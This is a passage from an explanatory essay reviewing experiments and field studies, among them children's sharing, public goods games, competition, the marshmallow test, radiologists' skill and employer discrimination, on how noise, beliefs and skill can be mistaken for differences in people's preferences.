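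Chavez and colleagues prefer the last model because it fits the choices better, and conclude that conventional methods got the difference backwards. But a model that fits choices better doesn't necessarily give a better account of what people want. In their model, a persistent error is a constant push towards one of the two options, and a constant push towards the safer one would look very much like a preference for safety. Calling it an error requires a normative assumption. The results are better evidence that the estimated sex difference is sensitive to such assumptions than that boys are more cautious than girls.

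### When choices and prices disagree

Noise can also make people's preferences seem to depend on how researchers ask about them. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have found that people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many concluded that people have no stable preferences and make them up when asked.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that stable preferences could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone slightly prefers $14 for certain to an even chance of $30 or nothing. When people choose between them, they make few mistakes, and 80 percent take the $14. When they name the sure amount they consider as good as the gamble, their answers are much more scattered, and only 55 percent name less than $14. People seem more risk-averse when they choose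 than when they name an amount, even though their preferences are the same and only the noise differs.

O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 747 experiments. In roughly 70 to 80 percent of them, people seemed more risk-averse when they chose. But even under the study's strictest assumptions about noise, 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

That test can miss real differences because it uses only group totals. For 424 of the experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues also knew how each person had answered both kinds of question, which allowed a more powerful test. They divided these data into 84 groupings and rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of them. Either people's preferences depended on the question, or noise didn't follow the bell curve that the test assumes.

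The differences had no consistent direction. When a gamble had two possible results, people tended to be more risk-averse in choosing between it and a sure amount than in valuing it. When the gamble had three, they tended to be more risk-averse in valuing it. A researcher who asked one group to choose and another to name prices could therefore find a difference in risk aversion between groups with the same tastes, and couldn't know in advance which group would look more cautious.

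## Experiments on sharing, cooperation, competition and waiting

People who guess when filling in a list of choices between gambles can look cautious. Experiments on fairness, kindness, competitiveness and patience have similar problems. Researchers first attributed differences in behaviour to what people want, and others later measured or varied another possible cause.

### Do small children want to share?

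Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. Some could give any number of them to another child who would come to the museum later. Others only said how many they should give, and a third group predicted how many they would give:

| Age | Gave | Said they should give | Predicted they would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.94 |
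| 5–6 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

At every age, children thought they should give about half, but the younger ones kept most of the stickers. They expected other children to share at least equally, so they didn't seem to be copying others' selfishness. Lack of self-control is also an unlikely explanation, because if the youngest had meant to share and then given in to temptation, they would have predicted an even split. Smith and colleagues also tested self-control with a game in which children must say "night" when they see a sun and "day" when they see a moon. Scores on this game did not explain why older children shared more. Smith and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds know the rule, but that children care more about it as they get older. If so, younger and older children differ in their values.

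The psychologist Nadia Chernyak and her colleagues suspected that many young children fail to share equally because they can't count well enough. For *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap* (Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues, 2016), they asked 92 children aged two and a half to five to divide four or six stickers between themselves and a sad puppet. They then tested counting by asking each child to put a given number of rubber ducks in a pond. They classed children as proficient counters if they could reliably put in the right number, up to six.

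Older children were more likely to divide the stickers equally, but age made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for counting skill. The odds of an equal split were about five times as high for proficient counters as for other children of the same age. In another experiment, 73 children divided toys between two puppets, so they gave up nothing by being fair. About a third of their divisions were still unequal, and counting skill again predicted which children divided equally.

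The direction of the mistakes also suggests a lack of skill. When children divided the stickers unequally, they gave the puppet the larger share 42 times and kept it themselves 39 times. Children who mainly wanted stickers would have kept the larger share much more often.

Children who count well may differ from poor counters in other ways, so *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers* (Chernyak, Harris and Cordes, 2022) tested whether practice at counting changes how children share. Across two studies with 316 children, a five-minute counting exercise made sharing fairer than a control activity did. UC Irvine's 2022 summary of the research gives more detail. In the first study, 97 children practised on cards with pictures of animals. The exercise led to fairer sharing among those who hadn't yet mastered counting, especially the older ones, but the sample was small and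 the analysis exploratory. In the second, with 219 children, the researchers also encouraged children to count the stickers they were about to share. The counting may have taught them how to make equal piles, but the encouragement may also have hinted that the adult wanted equal piles.

*Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors* (Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak, 2022), a study whose planned analysis was registered in advance, found a weaker link. The researchers gave 85 children ten stickers each to share with a puppet. Better counters came closer to an even split without giving more stickers overall. But only 29 children gave exactly five, and counting skill didn't predict which ones. The link also depended on task order. It appeared among children who had first helped a puppet finish a puzzle, but among those who shared first, poor counters came about as close to an even split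 as good ones. The researchers hadn't expected this and call for further investigation.

Even a strong link between sharing and counting skill would not explain the children's behaviour at the Boston museum. Smith and colleagues used four stickers so that even the youngest could recognise an equal split without advanced counting. A child who gave away a random number from zero to four would give two on average, but the three- and four-year-olds averaged half a sticker. Of the 58 children who had a real chance to share, 24 gave nothing, which requires no counting.

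Poor counting can therefore scatter children's choices around an even split, but it can't push most of them towards keeping the stickers. The experiments may have produced different results because Chernyak's team told children that the puppet was very sad, while the museum children knew nothing about the child who would get their stickers. Children who want to be fair may need to count the stickers to do so, which isn't necessary for children who want to keep them.

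Chernyak and her colleagues think motivation matters less than this suggests. *Explaining early moral hypocrisy* (Chernyak, Harris and Cordes, 2019) reports that children said they had shared fairly even when they hadn't, and that counting was related to how children shared but not to whether they knew the rule. Others still suspect that self-control plays a part, and *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* (2022) found that bringing self-control to mind made young children share more. But neither explanation accounts for the children who knew in advance that they would keep most of their stickers. Their preference for keeping them seems real, although only 11 of the children who had a real chance to share in that study were three or four.

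### Is cooperation kindness or confusion?

In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. Suppose four players have 20 coins each, and every coin in the pot pays 0.4 coins to each of them. A player who contributes a coin loses 0.6, but the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 coins. If one player keeps her 20 while the others contribute everything, she ends up with 44. A player who cares only about her own money should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

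Many people contribute anyway. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other players. About half were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent were *free riders*, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Economists commonly read this split as a difference in values between people who care about fairness and people who don't.

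But in this game a selfish player's mistakes look like kindness, because the selfish choice is to contribute nothing and anyone who misunderstands the rules can only err by giving too much. Someone who picks a number at random will contribute ten coins on average. If each coin in the pot paid 1.2 coins to every player, contributing everything would be the selfish choice, and the same random guesses would look like spite.

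James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion in a 1995 experiment. He paid some players according to how their earnings ranked within their group. One player could rise only if another fell, so contributing money to the group could not make it better off as a whole. Andreoni attributed contributions under these rules to confusion. Other players received the usual payments but also saw their rank, so that he could check how much knowing it changed their behaviour. They contributed more than the first group did, and he attributed the difference to kindness. On average, about 75 percent of people cooperated. About half of these were confused about the incentives, and the other half understood that they could earn more by keeping their money but contributed anyway.

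In another approach, people play with computers, so nobody else benefits from their contributions. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban did this in 2002 and attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion, which agrees with Andreoni's estimate.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had participants play public-goods games with computers to examine the supposed types of people. Participants knew they were playing with programs, but they still divided into the same types as in games with humans, and about half were conditional cooperators. Their play with computers correlated with their play with humans. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most money cooperated more. Passing the usual quiz on the rules did not guarantee that a player understood them.

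So when one student matches the others' contributions and another gives nothing, the second may be no more selfish and may just have understood the game better. We therefore can't infer much about someone's values from a label such as "conditional cooperator" unless the researcher has also checked what that person understood. But the experiment doesn't show that conditional cooperators are never kind. Someone who matches other people's contributions out of fairness could follow the same rule with a computer without thinking, just as someone who thanks shop assistants because she cares about them may also thank cash machines out of habit.

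Economists who defend the idea of conditional cooperation have varied the payoffs to test whether conditional cooperators understand the game. The conditional cooperators matched others' contributions only when this raised the group's total earnings, whereas confused players who just copied the others would have matched them either way. These economists think that conditional cooperators follow a social norm. Following it would reflect a value if they care about the norm for its own sake, and a constraint if they only fear disapproval.

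Players also tend to contribute less as a game goes on, and both sides can explain this. Kind players might become disappointed with selfish ones, or confused players might learn that contributing costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell faster when a player's own contribution had more influence on her earnings. They had predicted this because a player who loses 0.6 on each coin should notice the loss sooner than one who loses 0.2. They conclude that people are generally learning to help themselves and are not motivated by altruism.

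That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Learning can explain why contributions fall without explaining every contribution, and the players Andreoni counted as kind understood the incentives. These experiments suggest that researchers who treat every contribution as kindness would overestimate kindness by roughly a factor of two, with much larger errors for some individuals.

### Do men like competing more than women?

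In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* (2007), the economists Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had 40 men and 40 women add up two-digit numbers in five-minute rounds, in groups of two men and two women. In the first round, participants earned 50 cents per correct answer. The second round was a tournament in which the best of the four earned $2 per correct answer and the others got nothing. Each person then chose one of the two payment schemes for a third round. Men and women performed equally well, but 73 percent of the men chose the tournament, compared with 35 percent of the women.

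The men were also more overconfident. About 75 percent of them thought they had been the best in their group of four, compared with 43 percent of the women, when at most about a quarter could have been right. Someone who expects to win has a reason to enter a tournament even without a taste for competing.

Niederle and Vesterlund therefore tried to remove the effects of confidence and attitudes to risk with statistical controls, comparing men and women with the same measured characteristics. Among men and women who performed equally well, the gap in tournament entry was about 38 percentage points. Controlling for people's guesses about their rank reduced it to about 28.

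To account for risk, Niederle and Vesterlund asked participants whether they wanted tournament pay for work they had already done at 50 cents an answer. This choice involves the same kind of gamble on being the best, but it doesn't require performing in a contest. Controlling for this choice as well reduced the gap to about 16 points. They concluded that a sizeable part of the original gap came from different preferences for performing in a competition.

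That conclusion requires good measures of confidence and risk attitude, but each person gave only one guess and one yes-or-no choice. Controlling for a badly measured factor removes only part of its effect, and an analyst can easily mistake the rest for a difference in values.

Suppose men's confidence averages 7 on a ten-point scale and women's averages 5. Each point raises the chance of entering a tournament by 10 percentage points, and men and women differ in no other way. Men's entry rate will then be 20 percentage points higher than women's. Suppose, however, that the questionnaire measures confidence so imprecisely that half of the variation in scores within each sex is random error.

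Suppose a man and a woman both score 6. His score is low for a man, so bad luck probably lowered it, and men who score 6 have an average true confidence of 6.5. Her score is high for a woman, so good luck probably raised it, and women who score 6 have an average true confidence of 5.5. An analyst who controls for the score treats the two as equally confident, but the man is on average a point more confident, which makes him 10 percentage points more likely to enter. In this example, the analyst will wrongly report that men like competing more than women do.

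In general, if the control is the only cause of the gap and its errors are random, the false remainder is

(1 − r) × the whole gap

where r is the control's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores within each group that reflects real differences between people. Here r is 0.5, so half of the 20 points remain. As with unequal noise, surveying more people doesn't help.

Asking each person twice helps because, if the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two scores within each sex equals r. Each point of measured confidence would appear to raise the chance of entering by only 5 percentage points, because random error makes the effect look smaller than it is. Dividing 5 by r, which is 0.5 here, gives the true figure of 10. Since men and women are 2 points apart on average, confidence accounts for the whole gap of 20 percentage points between them.

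Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv used repeated measures this way in a 2019 paper based on the Caltech Cohort Study, which regularly surveys students at the California Institute of Technology and pays them according to their choices. When they corrected for measurement error, differences in confidence and risk attitude accounted for the gap in tournament entry. The correction works only if the errors in a person's repeated answers are unrelated. If a student misunderstands a question the same way twice, the two answers will agree and the measure will look more reliable than it is.

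Van Veldhuizen (2022), in *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices*, relied less on controls and instead used different experimental treatments to separate a taste for competition from the other explanations. He also concluded that risk attitudes and self-confidence drive the entire gap. This makes the Caltech result more convincing, because his result doesn't depend on the same statistical correction.

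Controlling for risk-taking can also hide a real difference between men and women in their taste for competition. Someone who loves contests may choose risky gambles in the laboratory because a gamble feels like a contest to her. An analyst who controls for those choices would then partly control for the taste for competition itself.

Researchers who believe in a separate taste for competition also point out that tournament choices predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In a 2014 study of Dutch secondary-school pupils, Thomas Buser, Niederle and Hessel Oosterbeek found that competitiveness accounted for about 20 percent of the difference between boys' and girls' choices of academic track. This shows that the tournament choice measures something important, but a mixture of confidence and boldness could predict the same decisions. Controlling for confidence and boldness can rule out this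 explanation only if both are measured reliably.

Even if no separate taste for competition remains, there is still a difference in values, because risk attitude is also a preference. Suppose two women each expect to get ten answers right, which would earn them $5 at 50 cents an answer or $20 if they won the tournament. The first turns down the tournament because she thinks she will lose, but would enter if she found out that she was the best in her group. The second knows that she has a one in three chance of winning and still prefers the certain $5, so better information wouldn't change her mind.

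Van Veldhuizen's result therefore attributes part of the difference to a different value, risk attitude, and the rest to beliefs. The estimate for risk attitude may be too high or too low, since guessing can distort measures of risk aversion. The part due to beliefs comes largely from overconfident men. If everyone learned their true rank, many men would leave the tournament, and some of the best women would probably enter it.

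### Does the marshmallow test measure patience?

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel began offering children at a Stanford nursery school a choice between one treat now and two if they waited for an adult to come back. In 1990, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that the children who had waited longer did better on university entrance tests years later. Among 35 children who could see the treats and had to find their own way of resisting them, waiting time correlated at 0.42 with verbal scores and 0.57 with mathematics scores. The test became famous as a measure of self-control.

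A child who doubts that the adult will bring the second treat has less reason to wait, however patient she is. Suppose the whole wait reduces the value of a marshmallow to her by a discount factor γ of 0.8, and she thinks the second one will arrive with probability p. If it doesn't, she can still eat the first one. Waiting is then worth

γ(1 + p)

compared with 1 for eating the marshmallow now. If p is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.52, so she waits. If p is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.88, so she eats. An observer who assumes that she trusts the adult completely would conclude that her γ must be below 0.5 and that she is very impatient. Distrust can look like impatience, just as a lack of cash can when researchers offer adults money now or later.

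Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, varied this trust in 28 children, most of them about four years old. An adult gave each child some worn crayons for an art project and promised to fetch better supplies if the child waited. For half of the children, the adult came back with the better supplies. For the other half, the adult came back, apologised and said there weren't any. The adult then did the same with a promise of better stickers. Finally, each child received a marshmallow and the offer of a second one for waiting 15 minutes.

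According to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, while those with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the unreliable group. Aslin was astounded because he had expected a difference of about a minute.

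The groups differed only in how the adult had behaved, so a difference in the children's characters is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But trust may not be the whole explanation, because children who had been let down twice may also have been annoyed or less willing to do what the adult wanted. Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata addressed part of this problem in a 2016 experiment in which children saw an adult treat someone else in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way. Those who saw the untrustworthy adult waited less, although the adult had broken no promise to them.

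These experiments show that beliefs can change how long a child waits, but they don't show how much of the ordinary variation between children comes from beliefs. To find out, researchers would need to measure each child's trust in the adult before an ordinary marshmallow test. Even among the children with the reliable adult, five of 14 gave up early. They may have been less patient, worse at resisting temptation, or still unsure about the second marshmallow.

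Later work has also weakened the evidence that how long a child waits predicts important things about their future. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) used data on more than 900 American children from a much wider range of families than Stanford's nursery, and concentrated on those whose mothers had not completed college. An extra minute of waiting at age four predicted school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. The correlation was about half as large as in the original work, and it fell by two-thirds when they controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Their version of the test stopped after seven minutes, so it could not distinguish a child who would have waited eight minutes from one who would have waited fifteen.

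Doebel, Michaelson and Munakata replied in 2020 that Watts and his colleagues had controlled for too much. Waiting for a marshmallow may take some of the same abilities as doing well on an early cognitive test, so controlling for test scores may remove part of the self-control that researchers want to study. The reply is reasonable, but it defends waiting time as a measure of useful abilities, which would make waiting time at least partly a measure of skill. A child who wants two marshmallows but can't think of a way to keep her hands off the first doesn't value the future less than a child who covers her eyes to resist it.

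## Records of decisions by doctors, shoppers and employers

Laboratory experiments usually involve a few hundred people and small sums of money. Records of real decisions can cover millions of choices with serious consequences, but they often leave out what people knew when they chose. A hospital's files show that a doctor prescribed antibiotics, but not how well she could diagnose the infection. To explain why two doctors decide differently, a researcher also needs the outcomes of similar patients assigned to them by chance, a direct measure of what each doctor knew, or other such evidence.

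### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

When doctors treat similar patients differently, economists have often assumed that the doctors are equally skilled and differ only in how they weigh the risks. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested this assumption on chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration. They started with about 5.5 million X-rays and kept 4.7 million, covering 3,199 radiologists.

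An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Among patients who arrive at the same hospital at similar times, the choice of radiologist is therefore largely random, so each radiologist should see about the same proportion of patients with pneumonia.

Chan and colleagues calculated a diagnosis rate and a miss rate for each radiologist. The miss rate is the proportion of all the radiologist's patients who go home without a pneumonia diagnosis and then receive one within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient between the same percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2 to 1.8 percent.

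If radiologists were equally accurate and some were just more cautious, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis would go to either a sick patient who would otherwise have been missed or a healthy one, so 100 extra diagnoses would prevent between 0 and 100 misses. Instead, Chan and colleagues found about 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses.

Radiologists who diagnosed more may also have missed more because their patients were sicker. Differences in patients' age, medical history and other characteristics would account for about 10 of the 29 extra misses. But in the 44 hospital areas where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, these differences would account for only 2 of 34 extra misses. The pattern also held in all 1,024 combinations of controls that Chan and colleagues tried.

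Ignoring differences in skill can lead to absurd conclusions. Researchers often use the random assignment of patients to doctors to estimate a treatment's effects, assuming that all doctors would rank the patients in the same order. With these data, that method would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia.

### Skill sets the curve and preference picks the point

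A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the proportion of sick patients a radiologist diagnoses against the proportion of healthy patients she diagnoses by mistake. If she becomes more willing to diagnose, both proportions rise and she moves up her curve. A more accurate radiologist has a higher curve because she can catch more sick patients for the same number of false alarms. Her preferences therefore determine where she ends up on the curve set by her skill.

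To place a radiologist on this graph, an analyst has to know how many of her patients had pneumonia. The records don't show this directly, because after a course of antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient was ill. Chan and colleagues estimated that 5.1 percent of the patients at risk had pneumonia. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 10 percent of these patients and misses it in another 1 percent. She has then caught 4.1 of the 5.1 percent who were sick, or 80 percent of the sick patients. The other 5.9 percent she diagnosed were healthy, which is about 6 percent of all healthy patients.

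Radiologists with more false alarms tended to catch fewer sick patients. If all radiologists were on one curve, those with more false alarms would catch more. The observed pattern doesn't depend on the 5.1 percent estimate, because a different estimate would move all the points without reversing it.

Differences in skill can also make doctors with the same values diagnose at different rates. Suppose two doctors each examine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Both think that missing a case is seven times as bad as giving antibiotics to a healthy patient. If a patient has pneumonia with probability p, the expected harm of not treating is 7p and the expected harm of treating is 1 − p. Both doctors should therefore treat whenever p is above 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Each sorts the X-rays into three piles, but the first doctor reads them more accurately:

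| Pile | First doctor: sick | First doctor: healthy | Chance of pneumonia | Second doctor: sick | Second doctor: healthy | Chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90 | 50 | 64% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Doubtful | 5 | 95 | 5% | 25 | 125 | 17% |
| Clear | 5 | 755 | 1% | 15 | 685 | 2% |

The first doctor treats only her suspicious pile, so she treats 140 patients and misses 10 cases. The second also treats his doubtful pile, because 17 percent is above the limit. He treats 300 patients and still misses 15 cases. An analyst who saw only the numbers treated, and assumed equal skill, would conclude that the second doctor was much more afraid of missing pneumonia.

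Lower skill doesn't always lead to more diagnoses. A doctor who could see nothing in an X-ray would put every patient's chance of disease at 10 percent, which is below the limit for treatment, and so would treat nobody.

Chan and colleagues used a similar model to estimate both accuracy and preferences. They measured accuracy by the correlation between what a radiologist sees and the patient's true condition, so 1 would be perfect and 0 useless:

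| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |

The radiologists' preferences did differ. By the rule in the example, a radiologist with a ratio of 5.60 would treat patients whose chance of pneumonia was above 15 percent, and one with a ratio of 7.91 would treat those above 11 percent. But skill mattered more: when Chan and colleagues gave simulated radiologists the same accuracy, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39 percent and the variation in miss rates by 78 percent. When they gave them the same preferences, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29 percent and the variation in miss rates hardly changed. These percentages don't have to add up to 100 because they come from separate simulations.

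The exact figures depend on the assumption that radiologists' impressions and patients' conditions follow bell curves. Under this assumption, each combination of correct diagnoses and false alarms fits only one level of accuracy. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more does not depend on the bell-curve assumption.

It is also unclear how much of the difference in preferences reflects a difference in values. In this model, a preference is anything that moves a radiologist away from the best threshold for her skill. A radiologist who underestimates her own accuracy may diagnose too many patients and seem unusually afraid of misses because of that false belief. Another may do the same because of a constraint, such as an employer who punishes misses harshly. Skill in the model also includes effort and help from colleagues. More accurate radiologists were older, read more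 chest X-rays and spent longer on their reports, which were shorter.

### Why the same rule for everyone can do harm

Telling all doctors in a hospital to diagnose at the same rate is reasonable if they differ only in their preferences, but it can do harm otherwise. Suppose the hospital orders the second doctor in the example to diagnose about as many patients as the first. He will then treat only his suspicious pile, which spares 125 healthy patients from unnecessary antibiotics but misses 25 more cases of pneumonia. Each miss is as bad as seven unnecessary treatments, so the extra misses do as much harm as 175 unnecessary treatments, more than the 125 that the order prevents.

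Chan and colleagues simulated holding all radiologists to the same threshold. Even the best uniform threshold left patients worse off overall, since it reduced false alarms but increased misses. An official who wrongly thought all radiologists were equally skilled would have expected a modest improvement. Adjusting the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped only a little.

Improving accuracy helped much more. In one simulation, combining the judgements of pairs of radiologists closed 35 percent of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That is probably the most such a policy could achieve, because the simulation assumed that the two radiologists' errors were unrelated. Training did better than a uniform threshold unless radiologists weighed misses and false alarms very differently from society as a whole.

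Researchers could use this method wherever cases are assigned at random, people try to match their decisions to a hidden fact, and at least one of the possible decisions later reveals that fact. Bail decisions are an example, because releasing a defendant reveals whether they commit another crime. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, which found that crime rises with more lenient judges about as much as if those judges had picked the extra defendants to release at random. Some lenient judges may therefore be worse at recognising who is dangerous, and an analyst who looks only at release rates could mistake this lack of skill for a greater concern for defendants' liberty.

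### What pharmacists buy for a headache

Patients' later diagnoses show whether a radiologist was right, but most shopping leaves no such record. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. People who buy Bayer may value something about the brand, or they may believe it works better. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at what experts buy for themselves.

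"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" combined American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the shoppers' knowledge and occupations. The average household chose national brands for 26 percent of its headache remedies, compared with 9 percent for pharmacists. Pharmacists and doctors together were 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than other people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and at the same time of year.

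The survey suggests that knowledge explains this difference. Respondents had to name the active ingredients of well-known headache remedies. The average person got 59 percent right, nurses 85 percent and pharmacists 89 percent. Shoppers who knew all the ingredients were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who knew none. Among people who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands were just as safe, having a medical job or a college degree made little difference to what they bought.

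Free samples at work are unlikely to explain the link with occupation, which was also sizeable among people who no longer had a job. The link also isn't just a result of better-educated or richer people avoiding brands. Nurses knew much more about headache remedies than lawyers did, although lawyers had more years of education and earned more.

Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand is really worth the same to experts as to everyone else, so they attribute any extra money that other shoppers pay for it to a mistake. But nobody assigned knowledge to the shoppers at random. A man who finds brands reassuring may never read the label, while one who doesn't care about them may learn the ingredients because he wants the cheapest equivalent. In that case, their different values would explain both what they know and what they buy.

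Another difficulty is that a belief can change how well a painkiller works. If a woman's headache improves more when she takes a brand she trusts, learning that the cheaper tablets are identical could take away a real benefit. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that pharmacists may both know more facts and be better at using them, so the study can't separate beliefs from skill.

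Experts buy national brands less often than other shoppers do, but the size of the gap depends on the product. For salt, sugar and baking soda, chefs bought the store brand 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 percent on average. Across 50 kinds of health product, being a pharmacist or doctor reduced it by about a quarter. Most shoppers who pay extra for branded food therefore seem to be paying for something that experts want too, whether better quality or the brand itself.

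### How ignorance about insurance looks like fear of risk

Economists have often estimated risk aversion from the insurance people buy. But someone who pays a lot extra for generous cover she is unlikely to need may be very averse to risk, or she may misunderstand the cheaper plan.

Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied a company with more than 50,000 employees. Its staff chose between a comprehensive health plan and a cheaper one with a high deductible, the amount patients must pay before the insurer starts to contribute. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments. Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though they could have expected to save a lot with the cheaper one, with little risk of a large loss.

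Handel and Kolstad surveyed a random sample of 4,500 employees and linked their answers to their insurance choices and medical claims. About 20 percent of employees wrongly thought the comprehensive plan gave them access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30 percent weren't sure. People who made this mistake gave up an average of $2,267 more by choosing the comprehensive plan than people who knew the truth. Employees also differed in how much time and paperwork they expected the cheaper plan to involve. For the median employee, each extra hour affected the choice as much as $119.

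To show what this does to estimates of risk aversion, Handel and Kolstad describe a bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing a smaller amount. Someone who didn't mind risk would accept any loss up to $1,000. The table shows the largest loss that the average employee would accept, according to models that allow for more and more of the other reasons to choose the comprehensive plan:

| What the model allows for | Largest acceptable loss |
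|---|---|
| Risk aversion and expected medical costs | $367 |
| Also the tendency to stay in last year's plan | $812 |
| Also mistaken beliefs and expected hassle | $913 |

The average employee seems extremely cautious in the first model but nearly indifferent to risk in the last. Most of this change comes from accounting for inertia, which Handel and Kolstad estimated by comparing existing employees with new ones, who had no previous plan to stay in. Adding the survey information removed more than half of the remaining estimated risk aversion.

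These results also affect what a company should do. The employer later withdrew the comprehensive plan, so everyone had to bear more risk. In the first model, this extra risk would be as bad for the average employee as losing $511. The equivalent loss is $148 in the second model and $62 in the last.

Employees took the survey soon after choosing their plans, so some may have answered in ways that justified their choice, and some may have learned about a plan by using it. Handel and Kolstad ran several checks for these problems. They also stress that the direction of the error depends on what people misunderstand. If employees had wrongly thought that the cheaper plan covered more doctors, they would have seemed more willing to take risks than they were. Two groups with the same attitude to risk could therefore appear to differ in either direction if they had heard different things about the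 plans.

### When a mistaken belief looks like prejudice

The same problem arises when an employer treats two groups differently. Economists usually distinguish two causes of discrimination. In *taste-based* discrimination, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group, which is a matter of values. In *statistical* discrimination, she doesn't dislike hiring them but believes they are less productive on average, so she uses group membership to guess how productive an individual will be.

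Economists have usually assumed that such beliefs are accurate, so when an employer favours one of two equally productive groups, they conclude that she is prejudiced. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that she may instead be wrong about how productive the groups are. They reviewed 105 studies of discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 65 discussed whether tastes or beliefs were responsible, but only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be mistaken, and only 7 tested for it.

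Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose an employer gives applicants a test and combines each score s with her belief about the average productivity μ of the applicant's group:

expected productivity = 0.8s + 0.2μ

She believes that men's average is 5, and she hires a man if his expected productivity is at least 6. This means that he needs a score of 6.25. A researcher who sends her otherwise identical applications from men and women discovers that women need 6.75. That proves she discriminates, but at least three explanations fit:

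| Women's average, according to the employer | Expected productivity she requires from women | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | She thinks the groups are equal but sets a higher standard for women |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | She thinks women are slightly less productive and sets a higher standard |
| 3 | 6 | She sets the same standard but thinks women are much less productive |

Bohren and colleagues call the full set of such combinations an *isodiscrimination curve*. A researcher who knows how productive women really are still can't tell where on the curve the employer is. If women's true average is 4.5 and he assumes that she knows this, he will pick the second explanation and report some prejudice. He will be wrong if she has no prejudice and thinks the average is 3, or if she thinks it is 5, in which case she is more prejudiced than he reports.

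To find out more, Bohren and colleagues suggest that researchers ask employers what they believe, correct those beliefs, or vary how much employers know about each applicant. The last method works because an employer relies less on her view of the group when she knows more about the individual. Suppose she now sees five scores from the same kind of test for each applicant. The average score she requires from a man falls to 6.05. If she required more from women only because she believed their average was lower, she now requires 6.15 from a woman, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. If she instead set a higher standard for women, she requires 6.47, and the gap shrinks only to 0.42.

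The extra information has to be of the same kind. If the researcher instead adds details of each applicant's education, the employer may think that education is more informative about men than about women, and that belief could change the gap.

### Asking employers what they believe

Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 people in the United States and India as workers to answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles and named the highest wage they would pay to hire each worker. The profiles included sex, age and country, as well as details such as a favourite film. An employer who hired someone received a cent for every correct answer, minus the wage, so wages in cents can be compared directly with scores.

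Afterwards, the employers estimated the average score of each group. The table shows how much higher the first group's wages, actual scores and estimated scores were:

| Groups | Wages | Actual scores | Employers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians compared with Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Younger compared with older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

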